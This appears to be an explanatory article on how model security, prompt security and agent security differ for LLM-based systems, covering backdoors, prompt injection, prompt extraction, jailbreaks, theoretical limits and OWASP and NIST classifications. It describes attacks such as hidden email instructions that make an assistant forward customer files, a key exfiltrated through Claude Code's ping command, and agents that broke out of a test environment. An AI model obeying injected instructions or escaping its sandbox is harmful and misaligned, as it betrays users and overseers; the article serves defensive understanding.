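# How AI model security, prompt security and agent security differ

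## What each kind of security protects

AI security protects AI systems from people who want to steal, corrupt or misuse them. For systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text, this work divides roughly into model security, prompt security and agent security. Researchers and companies use all three terms but have no agreed definitions for them, partly because one attack often passes through several parts of the same system.

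### The parts of a system

The developer of a language model, meaning the company that trains it, first gathers training data, a very large body of text taken largely from public sources. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. In practice, anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer usually then trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and human judgements, so that it gives helpful answers and refuses harmful requests.

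In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while the contents of its context window change. The context window is all the text and other data the model reads at once, whoever wrote it. It includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the builder who makes an application from the model, as well as the user's request and any documents, web pages or emails the application fetches. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of these applications' weaknesses to the fact that data and instructions share one channel. A builder can put markers around an email to show that it is only data, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence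 and don't enforce the separation.

An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The software sends the context to the model, which returns a tool call, a request for an action such as searching an inbox or running code. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and repeats the process until the task ends. For most useful work, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, that other systems accept as proof of permission. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes from one session and adds them to the context in a later one.

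### Three definitions

Model security protects a trained model, its weights and its training data from tampering and theft. Tampering mostly means poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the weights so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights from a server or by reconstructing all or part of it from its answers, which is called model extraction.

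Prompt security aims to stop crafted input from overriding a model's instructions or getting the model to reveal them. Agent security limits and checks what one deployed agent can reach and do with its tools, credentials and memory. Under its central rule, least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. This rule is much older than language models.

| | Model security | Prompt security | Agent security |
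|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Weights and training data | The instructions in force, and their secrecy | The files, accounts and systems within the agent's reach |
| Access the attacker needs | Control over some training data or over the weights; for extraction, only the ability to ask questions | A place to type, or control over an email, page or document that the model will read | Influence over the model, a stolen credential or a compromised tool; some failures need no attacker |
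| When the attack happens | Poisoning: during training or before a builder adopts the model. Theft: any time afterwards | While the model is in use | While the agent acts, or sessions later if the attack sits in memory |
| Who can repair it | The developer; a builder without the weights can only switch models | The builder, with some help from the developer | The deployer (who runs the application), the builder and sometimes the user |
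| What repair means | Retraining or replacing the model; nothing recalls stolen weights | Changing what enters the context window and how the application handles it | Revoking or narrowing access, and cleaning out memory |

The row on access is based on the work of Vassilev and colleagues, who sort attackers by whether they control the training data, the model, or outside resources that the model will read, or can only send it queries. Control of the training data or the model is associated with attacks on model security, and the other two capabilities mostly with attacks on prompts. Extraction is an exception, because the attacker steals the model using only queries.

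Who can fix a security problem depends on who controls the affected part, and different companies often control different parts. A firm that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, and the model's developer cannot revoke an access token in that firm's mail system. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the work accordingly. Developers keep working on defences against injected instructions and poisoned memory. Deployers isolate the agent, restrict its access and monitor it, and users decide which permissions to grant or withdraw. Prompt security is harder to assign to one party, because some developers also repair it by changing the model's weights, training the model to rank the system prompt above text from users and third parties.

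### One leak by three routes

Suppose a firm gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming mail, looks up customer files and sends replies. One company trained the model, a second built the assistant, and the firm deployed it. If a customer's file reaches an outsider, the cause could be any of several quite different failures.

The cause might be a backdoor. The builder took a free model from a public repository, and whoever uploaded it had trained it to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, perhaps an odd product code. The attacker sends the firm an ordinary-looking email containing that trigger, and the model requests a search for the customer's file and a reply with the file attached. The email doesn't need to contain any instruction because the behaviour is already in the model's weights. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research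 in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) and additional safety training. The builder probably has to replace the model.

A hidden instruction would produce the same leak even from a sound model. The attacker sends an email that tells the assistant, in white text on a white background, to find the customer's file and forward it to an outside address. The assistant opens the email as part of its normal work, the instruction enters the context window alongside the builder's own, and the model follows it. Both the Frontier Model Forum and Vassilev and colleagues describe versions of this attack. The model followed instructions as its developer trained it to, but the system didn't separate the mail it was meant to summarise from the instructions it was meant to follow. The builder might strip out invisible text, which would stop this email but not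 a better disguised one. A more thorough change is to have a model without tools read the outside mail and pass only a few fixed fields, such as the sender's name and order number, to the model that has tools.

Someone can also steal a customer's file without touching the model or the prompt. When the firm set up the assistant, it issued an access token that opens every customer file, because that was quicker than working out which files the assistant needed. A contractor finds the token in a log and downloads the file without the model running. The firm revokes the token and issues one with narrower access. Such broad access can also cause accidents. If an employee asks the assistant to send a customer her file, it might attach somebody else's. The Frontier Model Forum counts such accidents among the risks of agent security, though its brief concentrates on attacks.

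To the firm, the backdoor and the hidden instruction look much alike, since in both cases an email comes in and a file goes out. Swapping the model could help tell them apart, because a different model would probably not react to the product code but might well obey the hidden instruction. A list of the assistant's actions would not be enough to identify an attack, because the assistant should forward a customer's file when an account manager asks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines attacks by context, so the same action may be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it, what objective the agent is pursuing, and whether the action serves that objective.

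A narrower token would have reduced the damage on all three routes. If it opened only the file of the customer whose case was being handled, an attacker could get at most that one file, and only while the case was being handled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues more generally for treating the model as an untrusted component and having software outside it block forbidden actions, whatever their cause. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, likewise argues that a well-behaved model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who has taken over the model's instructions gains nothing if the system refuses the resulting action.

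That holds only for actions the firm can forbid without blocking work it needs done. If the assistant's job includes sending customer files to outside accountants, a complete ban on sending them to outsiders won't work. The firm needs a list of approved recipients, and somebody has to keep that list correct. The narrow token also doesn't remove the backdoor, which would still be in the model when the firm gave it its next task.

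### Overriding instructions and reading them out

The hidden order in the email is a prompt injection, which is input that makes a model depart from its instructions. The name dates from September 2022, just after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated told it to ignore its directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text as if the programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added seven months later that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,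 given how current models work.

Injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's result. The user is the attacker in direct injection. According to *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), the attacker in indirect injection is the owner or supplier of the outside material. The user is then often the victim.

The 2022 post also shows how an attacker can get a model to reveal its instructions. Willison told GPT-3 to output "LOL" instead of a translation, followed by a copy of its full prompt, and the model printed the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues call this prompt extraction. The attacker can do this without interfering with the application's other work, and may learn a trade secret, if the prompt took skill to write, or a hint for a later attack. If the email assistant's system prompt names the manager whose requests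 it should handle without checks, an outsider who reads it knows whom to impersonate. Similar requests can extract other contents of the context window, such as database rows that the builder meant the model only to summarise.

A builder can make much of this leakage harmless by keeping passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt. The builder has no comparable defense against overriding, because the application cannot run without instructions.

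### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to break its developer's content rules, for instance by asking for a forbidden recipe as part of a story. People often call this prompt injection too, but Willison disagrees in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) and the series *Prompt injection* (2025), arguing that prompt injection occurs only when an application concatenates its builder's trusted text with somebody else's untrusted text. Prompt injection therefore needs an application whose instructions it can subvert, while a jailbreak can succeed against a model with no application around it.

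Two examples from Willison show why the difference matters for defence. In one, a user asks for a bedtime story like the ones a grandmother used to tell, full of napalm recipes. In the other, an email contains instructions for the assistant to search for the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may block the first request but miss the second, because nothing in the second is objectionable in itself and it would be ordinary if it came from the mailbox's owner.

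Willison also thought jailbreaking was much less dangerous than prompt injection, and mostly a source of embarrassing screenshots. He wrote that in March 2024, when models could do far less, and it has held up less well than his claim that the possible harm from an injection attack depends on what the application can do. An attacker might make a translation program talk like a pirate, but could make an email assistant send away customer files.

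Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat applications put some of their content rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides the prompt has done both. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as direct attacks by the user, but they also describe jailbreak techniques hidden in outside documents.

### Where authors put prompt injection

Authors classify prompt injection less consistently than any other attack. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes a seven-layer framework in which "model security" covers hostile inputs, jailbreaking, poisoning and unauthorised access, and agent execution is a separate layer. The Frontier Model Forum puts prompt injection under agent security, while noting that it is older than agents. Chhabra and colleagues go further and call the prompt itself the primary security threat to any agent. Rashidi groups injection with jailbreaking,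 as attacks that manipulate a model's outputs or decisions, and separates both from the security of what happens afterwards. Vendors are no more consistent. CloudSEK's *AI Model Security Threats* (2026) includes prompt injection, and Airia's *AI Model Security vs. Agent Security* (2026) assigns prompt scanners to the "model era".

All of these choices are defensible. An injection enters through the context window, works because of what the model learned in training, and does its worst damage through tools. An author interested in why it works will think of the model, while one interested in the damage will think of the agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the agent as being turned into a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf.

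*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) offers a stricter test. Two targets of attack belong to separate layers only if defenders at one cannot detect an attack on the other without extra instruments, and the controls that work at one do not apply at the other. Separate layers can still share a component, as two of the survey's own layers share the same weights. Model security and prompt security meet the first condition, since inspecting a model before installing it will not reveal a hostile email that arrives later. They meet the second only in part, because training a model to rank its instructions protects the prompt by changing the model.

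Prompt and agent security are also hard to separate because, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) observes, an agent's effective authorisation is written in natural language, in the system prompt, the user's instruction and the conversation so far. If only a sentence in the system prompt stops the email assistant from sending files to strangers, overriding the prompt also removes the access control. A list of allowed recipients in the mail server, which the model cannot edit, would still apply after the prompt was overridden.

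## Theoretical arguments for and against separating them

A list of allowed recipients in the mail server guarantees that no message goes to any other address, provided that the server works and every message passes through it. The firm can't get a comparable guarantee about the model or the prompt, and people who want to keep the three kinds of security separate start from this difference. Their opponents reply that the mail server's rules depend on the model anyway.

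### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount, and it could sell this as a service. The researchers ask whether the bank can find out.

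The authors call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

If the bank can only query the model, the result holds for any model. The company adds a check for a digital signature, which is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the answer, and otherwise the model answers as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Someone who read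 the weights might still notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it.

The result is narrower for a bank that can read the weights. It covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish these from genuine random numbers, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one kind of network, this is a lattice problem of the sort that underlies post-quantum encryption. Even if the bank demanded proof that the company followed the procedure, it could still receive a backdoored model unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

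Large language models are not networks of this kind. The construction needs weights from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). Other researchers have extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, an extremely strong way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a "heavy cryptographic hammer". For the firm with the email assistant, the theorems rule out any general test that certifies a model as clean from its answers alone, but they don't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor this well in a model the firm might download.

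They also assume an attacker who controls the training. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is more limited. Suppose the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and get a working copy of the rule. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easily learned secret, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and with a cryptographically hard one both stayed at chance. The defender needs labelled examples,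 however, which a firm would probably get only from red-teaming or from investigating a past attack.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. One example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on some 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two answers. After several rounds with fresh random numbers, the user takes the most common result. This works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The paper proves similar results where the correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class that includes shallow decision trees. Correct replies to customers' emails follow no such formula, so the method is of little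 use for the assistant.

The remaining option is to control the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it ran a standard algorithm correctly, using random numbers supplied by the customer or a group of servers. This would suit a customer who is only renting computing power. They leave open the harder case of a customer who is also buying expertise, as firms that get their model from a developer usually are.

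### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

Willison hoped to match the fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The programmer writes a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". If the name entered is "delete all customers", the database searches for a customer with that name. The programmer doesn't have to recognise the attack, because the database never treats what fills the gap as a command.

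In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Builders can mark outside text as data, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for suspicious phrases, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection, and tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it.

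This is an argument from how models work. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn it into a theorem. A model begins by converting each token into a vector, and it uses the same table of vectors for every source. "Forward" therefore starts out identical in the builder's prompt and in a stranger's email. Later layers add context and may partly separate the two. Suppose somebody has to guess from one of the model's internal states whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

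½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce the same distribution of states and 1 if their states never overlap. Any overlap means some mistakes. Training can correct the model's behaviour on the wordings it includes, but it includes finitely many, and the attacker can choose from an unlimited supply. The authors conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee that a disguised instruction will never change what it does.

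The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a model can still perform well without one. The two small models that Pant and colleagues tested refused all five attacks. They assume that the internal states overlap in the later layers, and they support this with measurements from one model. The last step of their argument applies to nearly anything a machine learns from examples. No finite set of tests can prove, for instance, that a spell-checker handles every possible sentence. The theorem still supports the comparison with databases, because parameterised queries do come with a guarantee. It does not cover models that give each token a source label that no text can forge, and they cite an early design of this kind. The missing boundary comes from how language models are usually built, which may change.

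### Behaviour that training only makes rarer

A model that always knew whose words it was reading might still do what its developer had trained it not to do. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem requires that α is above zero, that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts are distinguishable. Distinguishable means that each further sentence typical of the bad part raises the log-likelihood ratio in favor of that part by at least β on average.

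The attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad part. Each sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β, much as each new clue shifts a detective's suspicion, and after enough sentences the whole model behaves like P₋. The number of sentences needed is at most

(1/β) (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4),

where ε is the remaining gap between the model's average behaviour and the bad level the attacker is aiming for. What matters is that α appears only inside a logarithm. With β = 5, at the low end of the authors' estimates for Llama models, and ε = 0.1, an attacker can bring out a component with a weight of one in a million using about three and a half sentences. If further training made it a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than a sentence and a half more.

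A system prompt that tells the model to behave well makes the attack longer, in proportion to the prompt's length, but doesn't prevent it. In a test on Llama 2 13B, such a prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The test used a specially trained copy of the model to stand in for P₋, because nobody can extract the real component, if there is one. The paper only assumes that a current model is such a mixture, and describes this as one way to make the problem tractable. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, and a limit on prompt length could in principle prevent the attacker from using as many sentences as the attack needs.

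The theorem applies better to jailbreaks than to hidden instructions in email. It concerns behaviour that is bad in itself, whereas an attacker who hides instructions in an email may only need the assistant to forward a file, which is part of its job and which no developer would train away. On either account, a builder who works only on the model and its prompt can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but can't guarantee that none will work.

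### The confused deputy and least privilege

The theory behind agent security is older and comes from ordinary computing. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a certain system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file the user named, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

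No single line of the compiler was wrong, but the compiler "serves two masters", as Hardy puts it, and had no way to indicate which master's authority it was using for which file. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that each causes another problem. For instance, if the compiler refused to write to the system directory, it would also block users who are entitled to write there. The solution was to use capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to an object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler has its own ticket for the statistics. The user has no ticket for the billing file and so cannot give the compiler one.

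An email assistant is in the compiler's position when a stranger's message gets it to use the firm's access token. David C thinks the assistant's position is worse, and calls language models "inherently confusable". The compiler's code determines which ticket goes with which job, but a model's choice depends on everything in its context window, including the stranger's message. Giving a model two tickets therefore doesn't ensure that it uses each for the right job.

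The firm can still decide which tickets the assistant holds. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) quotes their main reason for it, that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". That reason applies whatever made the program go wrong. Two of their other principles, as summarised in *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, matter as much here. The system must check every access to every object, and it should forbid any access that is not explicitly permitted.

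Software outside the model can apply all three because a tool call is a definite request, such as to send file 4417 to a given address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the position paper that treats the model as untrusted, proposes a reference monitor, a component that checks each request against a written policy before it is carried out. If the monitor looks only at the request and the policy, the wording of the email can't affect its decision. The guarantee holds only if the policy is right, every request passes through the monitor, and the monitor withstands attack, including attack by the model. But an engineer can check most of these conditions without knowing what the model will do. According to the same paper, narrowing the policy also never allows a request that was already blocked, which nobody can guarantee when retraining a model.

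### What two imperfect layers add up to

Suppose an attacker sends the email assistant 100 messages with hidden instructions. The model obeys 5 per cent of them, and access rules stop 90 per cent of the resulting actions. These figures are invented. If the layers fail independently, the expected number of successful attacks is

100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5.

Neither layer is impressive alone, and together they let through one attack in 200. That still isn't very safe, because if each message succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

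The multiplication is valid only if the rules stop 90 per cent of the actions that this attacker asks for. Suppose the figure comes from a test in which nine out of ten hidden instructions told the assistant to send a file to an unknown address, which the recipient list blocks, and the tenth asked for something the rules allow. An attacker who has worked out the rules will send only the tenth kind. The model still obeys five of the 100 messages, but the rules now stop none of them, so successes rise from 0.5 to 5 even though neither layer has got worse. The model may also obey more than 5 per cent of these messages, since an instruction to do something ordinary looks more like its normal work.

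In this firm, the attacker might tell the assistant to mention in its next reply to each customer that the company's bank account has changed. The assistant is allowed to write to these customers, and only the text of the replies is harmful. The rules still force the attacker to give up on copying the customer files and turn to payment fraud. A list of the worst things an attacker could do with the permitted actions alone would be more useful to the firm than a percentage, which describes the rules' effect poorly.

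*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes a real case of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. A hidden instruction in a code file told the agent to read a secret key and ping an address whose name contained the key. The computer had to look up that name, which sent the key to a server the attacker controlled.

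Independence is also doubtful if the second layer is another language model that judges whether an action looks safe. The same paper cites research in which attackers optimised one piece of text against the model and another against its guard, then combined them to get past both.

### The case against separating them

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for enforcement outside the model, but its list of unsolved problems is a good summary of the case against relying on it. A monitor can enforce a rule like "send files only to these addresses", but what a firm wants is closer to "don't share anything sensitive with people who shouldn't have it". Formal policy languages can't express words like "sensitive", because their meaning depends on context. The right policy also changes with the task. For example, sending a customer's file to the accountants may be correct during the week of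 an audit but a breach the week after. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can fix its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task isn't known until the user types it.

Someone or something must therefore translate the user's sentence into rules. The translation is correct if the rules and the sentence agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach, but nobody can check this mechanically because the sentence is ambiguous. Builders usually use a language model for the translation, which an attacker may be able to poison or mislead. The guarantee from the access rules is then only as good as the model's interpretation of the sentence.

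A clean separation is also difficult because agents sometimes need to follow instructions in outside material. They learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, and a manager may tell an assistant to do whatever the auditors ask in their emails. The auditors' words are then both outside data and legitimate instructions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an account of prompt injection as role confusion, in which the application's interface defines who may give orders, but the model's internal representations determine whose orders it follows.

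Tracking where information came from doesn't solve this problem. Software can label each email with its source, but once a model has processed several texts together, nobody knows which of them shaped the output. The safe course is to give the output the labels of all those texts. After a few steps, everything carries every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to allow.

The line between model and prompt security is open to a similar objection. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in the context window, and in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a prompt brings out a rare behaviour already present in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do distinguish a backdoor, which takes a secret key to use, from an ordinary weakness, which anyone might find and exploit. That separates two kinds of attacker, though the resulting misbehaviour can look the same to the firm.

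### The separatists' reply

Those who favor separation can answer that many useful rules don't require anyone to judge intent. The distinction between authors is lost inside the model, but the surrounding software can keep it, because it fetched the email and has a record of which account sent it. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If a customer writes in, the assistant can open that customer's file and no other. Even if the message contains a hidden instruction and the model obeys it, the assistant can only open a file the customer could have asked for anyway. The firm does have to verify the sender, but there are established ways to do that.

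The theorem on instructions and data supports this reply. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls, because their argument depends on authorisation happening where trusted and untrusted text have already mixed.

Tallam argues for separation from the opposite direction, by supposing that prompt injection is completely solved. Two agents each retrieve records from a different database, and a third combines them into an answer for an employee. Even though no outsider has deceived the agents, the firm still has to know whether the employee may see the combined records, which might identify a person whom neither database identifies alone. It also has to know what happens if someone revokes the employee's access halfway through. Perfect access rules, in turn, wouldn't stop a stranger from changing what an agent writes in a permitted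 email, so Tallam calls the two problems "complementary, not reducible".

This is a convincing reason to treat authorisation separately. It is less reassuring about how well the rules will work, since every retrieval in Tallam's example was allowed and a monitor that checked them one at a time would have passed them all. Rashidi adds that every enforcement mechanism in a survey of 39 papers assumes that the policy was written correctly. An agent may also find a path that the monitor doesn't cover. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment partly through a service for fetching software packages, which was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense because it could make internet requests that the agents could not.

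Dropping the assistant's privileges to the sender's level also prevents it from doing some of the work the firm wants done. An auditor has no right to open customer files directly, so the assistant couldn't open them in response to an auditor's email, even during the audit. The firm can make an exception, for example by having an employee approve each request, but then someone has to judge intent again, though only for the requested file.

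## How standards, risk lists and laws draw the lines

Standards bodies and legislators have to draw lines before theorists settle that argument, because a risk list needs headings and a law has to make somebody responsible. The main documents divide the field by different criteria: what the attacker does, whether the model can act, which part of the system fails, who runs it, or who sold it. The firm with the email assistant could look up one attack in several of these documents and find a different account in each of what went wrong and who should fix it.

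### Sorting by attack

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is organized by type of attack. It first separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, as the bank's loan model did, from generative AI, which produces text or images. For generative systems, it has a section on supply-chain attacks, which include poisoned training data and poisoned models. Two more sections cover direct prompting by the user and indirect prompt injection. So far, this division roughly matches the one between model security and prompt security.

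Vassilev and colleagues gave agents two paragraphs in March 2025. They noted that agents are open to many of the attacks already described, that tools let those attacks do more harm, and that security research specifically on agents was still at an early stage. They hardly treated agent security as a separate category, and mostly presented agents as a setting where attacks on prompts do more harm.

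The taxonomy's index also groups the same attacks by the attacker's aim: stopping the system from working, making it work wrongly, getting private information, or bypassing its restrictions to misuse it. Prompt injection appears under all four aims. An attacker who wants a customer's file could use either a backdoor or a hidden instruction, and the index lists both under privacy. The firm therefore can't tell from the aim alone which part of its system to repair.

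The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It leaves out a contractor who downloads the file with a stolen access token, as well as failures without an attacker, such as the assistant attaching the wrong customer's file. That limit is reasonable for a document about machine learning, and NIST has other publications on passwords and permissions. But it excludes much of what agent security deals with, so the two paragraphs are a poor measure of how important agent security is.

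MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, divides attacks into steps. Its ATLAS catalogue lists techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them by immediate purpose, such as gaining initial access, keeping it or getting data out. One attack usually spans several entries. In the email example, the hidden instruction counts as prompt injection when the model reads it, and the file leaving the firm counts as exfiltration. Separating the steps helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it is less useful for dividing up security work, since each step may involve a part of the system that a different company controls.

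### Components and actors

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten worst risks in web applications. Its lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, a company that tests AI agents. Two of the lists cover systems built on language models: the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December (OWASP, 2025), and the older Top 10 for LLM Applications, which got a new edition the following August (OWASP, 2026).

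The new edition is the first to state the boundary between the two lists. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a security company, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, with tools, memory that persists between sessions and the ability to cause effects elsewhere. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, gives the same rule in a post by one of the people who led the new edition.

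Under this rule, the same email can belong to either list. If the firm's assistant only summarises mail, it is a component, and a hidden instruction in an email is a case of Prompt Injection, the first entry on the LLM list. If the firm then lets the assistant send mail, the same instruction becomes Agent Goal Hijack, the first entry on the agentic list, even though the attack and the model haven't changed. Sorting deployments this way helps a firm decide which list to read, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the handling of the prompt or in the agent's access.

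Each of the first six entries in the agentic list is closely related to an entry in the LLM list. The pairs below are based on the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and on the scope of the LLM entries.

| Agentic list | What goes wrong | Nearest entries in the LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | Prompt Injection |
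| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent misuses a legitimate tool | Excessive Agency |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks credentials it has inherited | Excessive Agency |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plugin or other agent changes its behaviour | Supply Chain |
| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | Improper Output Handling |
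| Memory and Context Poisoning | Someone corrupts the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves | Data and Model Poisoning; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

Excessive Agency fits OWASP's rule worst. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In Respan's examples, a mail extension that only needs to read a mailbox can also send messages, a connection meant only for reading data uses an account that can delete records, and an important action goes ahead without anyone confirming it. The first two are failures of least privilege, and none of the three can happen to a model that only produces text. By OWASP's rule, the entry therefore belongs in the agentic list. OWASP kept it in the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the agentic list, and moved it from sixth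 place to third in the first ranking to take some account of recorded incidents.

The same edition widened Prompt Injection to include injections that persist in memory and the damage an agent can do after an injection. Memory and downstream consequences are two of the three things that make a model an actor, so the list for components now covers both again. In a post for Zenity, the list's co-leader separates risks that belong to the model from those that do harm only once the model can act, and concludes that most of the list is the second kind. The co-leader is well placed to judge, but also works for a company whose product blocks agents' actions.

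The two lists overlap too much to define separate fields, but their advice is similar. The LLM list, as quoted by Invicti, tells builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. In September, OWASP (2026) also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing limits on agents while they run. In the theoretical dispute, OWASP has in effect sided with those who want enforcement outside the model.

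Neither list has a heading that matches prompt security as a whole. The LLM list puts overriding a model's instructions under Prompt Injection and extracting them under Hidden Context Exposure, which ranks eighth. Hidden Context Exposure was called System Prompt Leakage until this year. The new name reflects that the hidden part of a context window can also hold other material, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. The list advises builders to assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

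### Where model theft went

Model Theft was the tenth entry in OWASP's 2023 LLM list. The 2025 edition moved it into Unbounded Consumption, which is mainly about applications that let users run up too much computing. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers three ways of stealing a model, along with floods of requests and ruinous cloud bills. The three are model extraction, using the model's answers to train another that behaves the same way, and harvesting the weights through a side channel, which is information that leaks from the way a system runs. The entry moved up to sixth place in 2026 and still covers theft by cloning.

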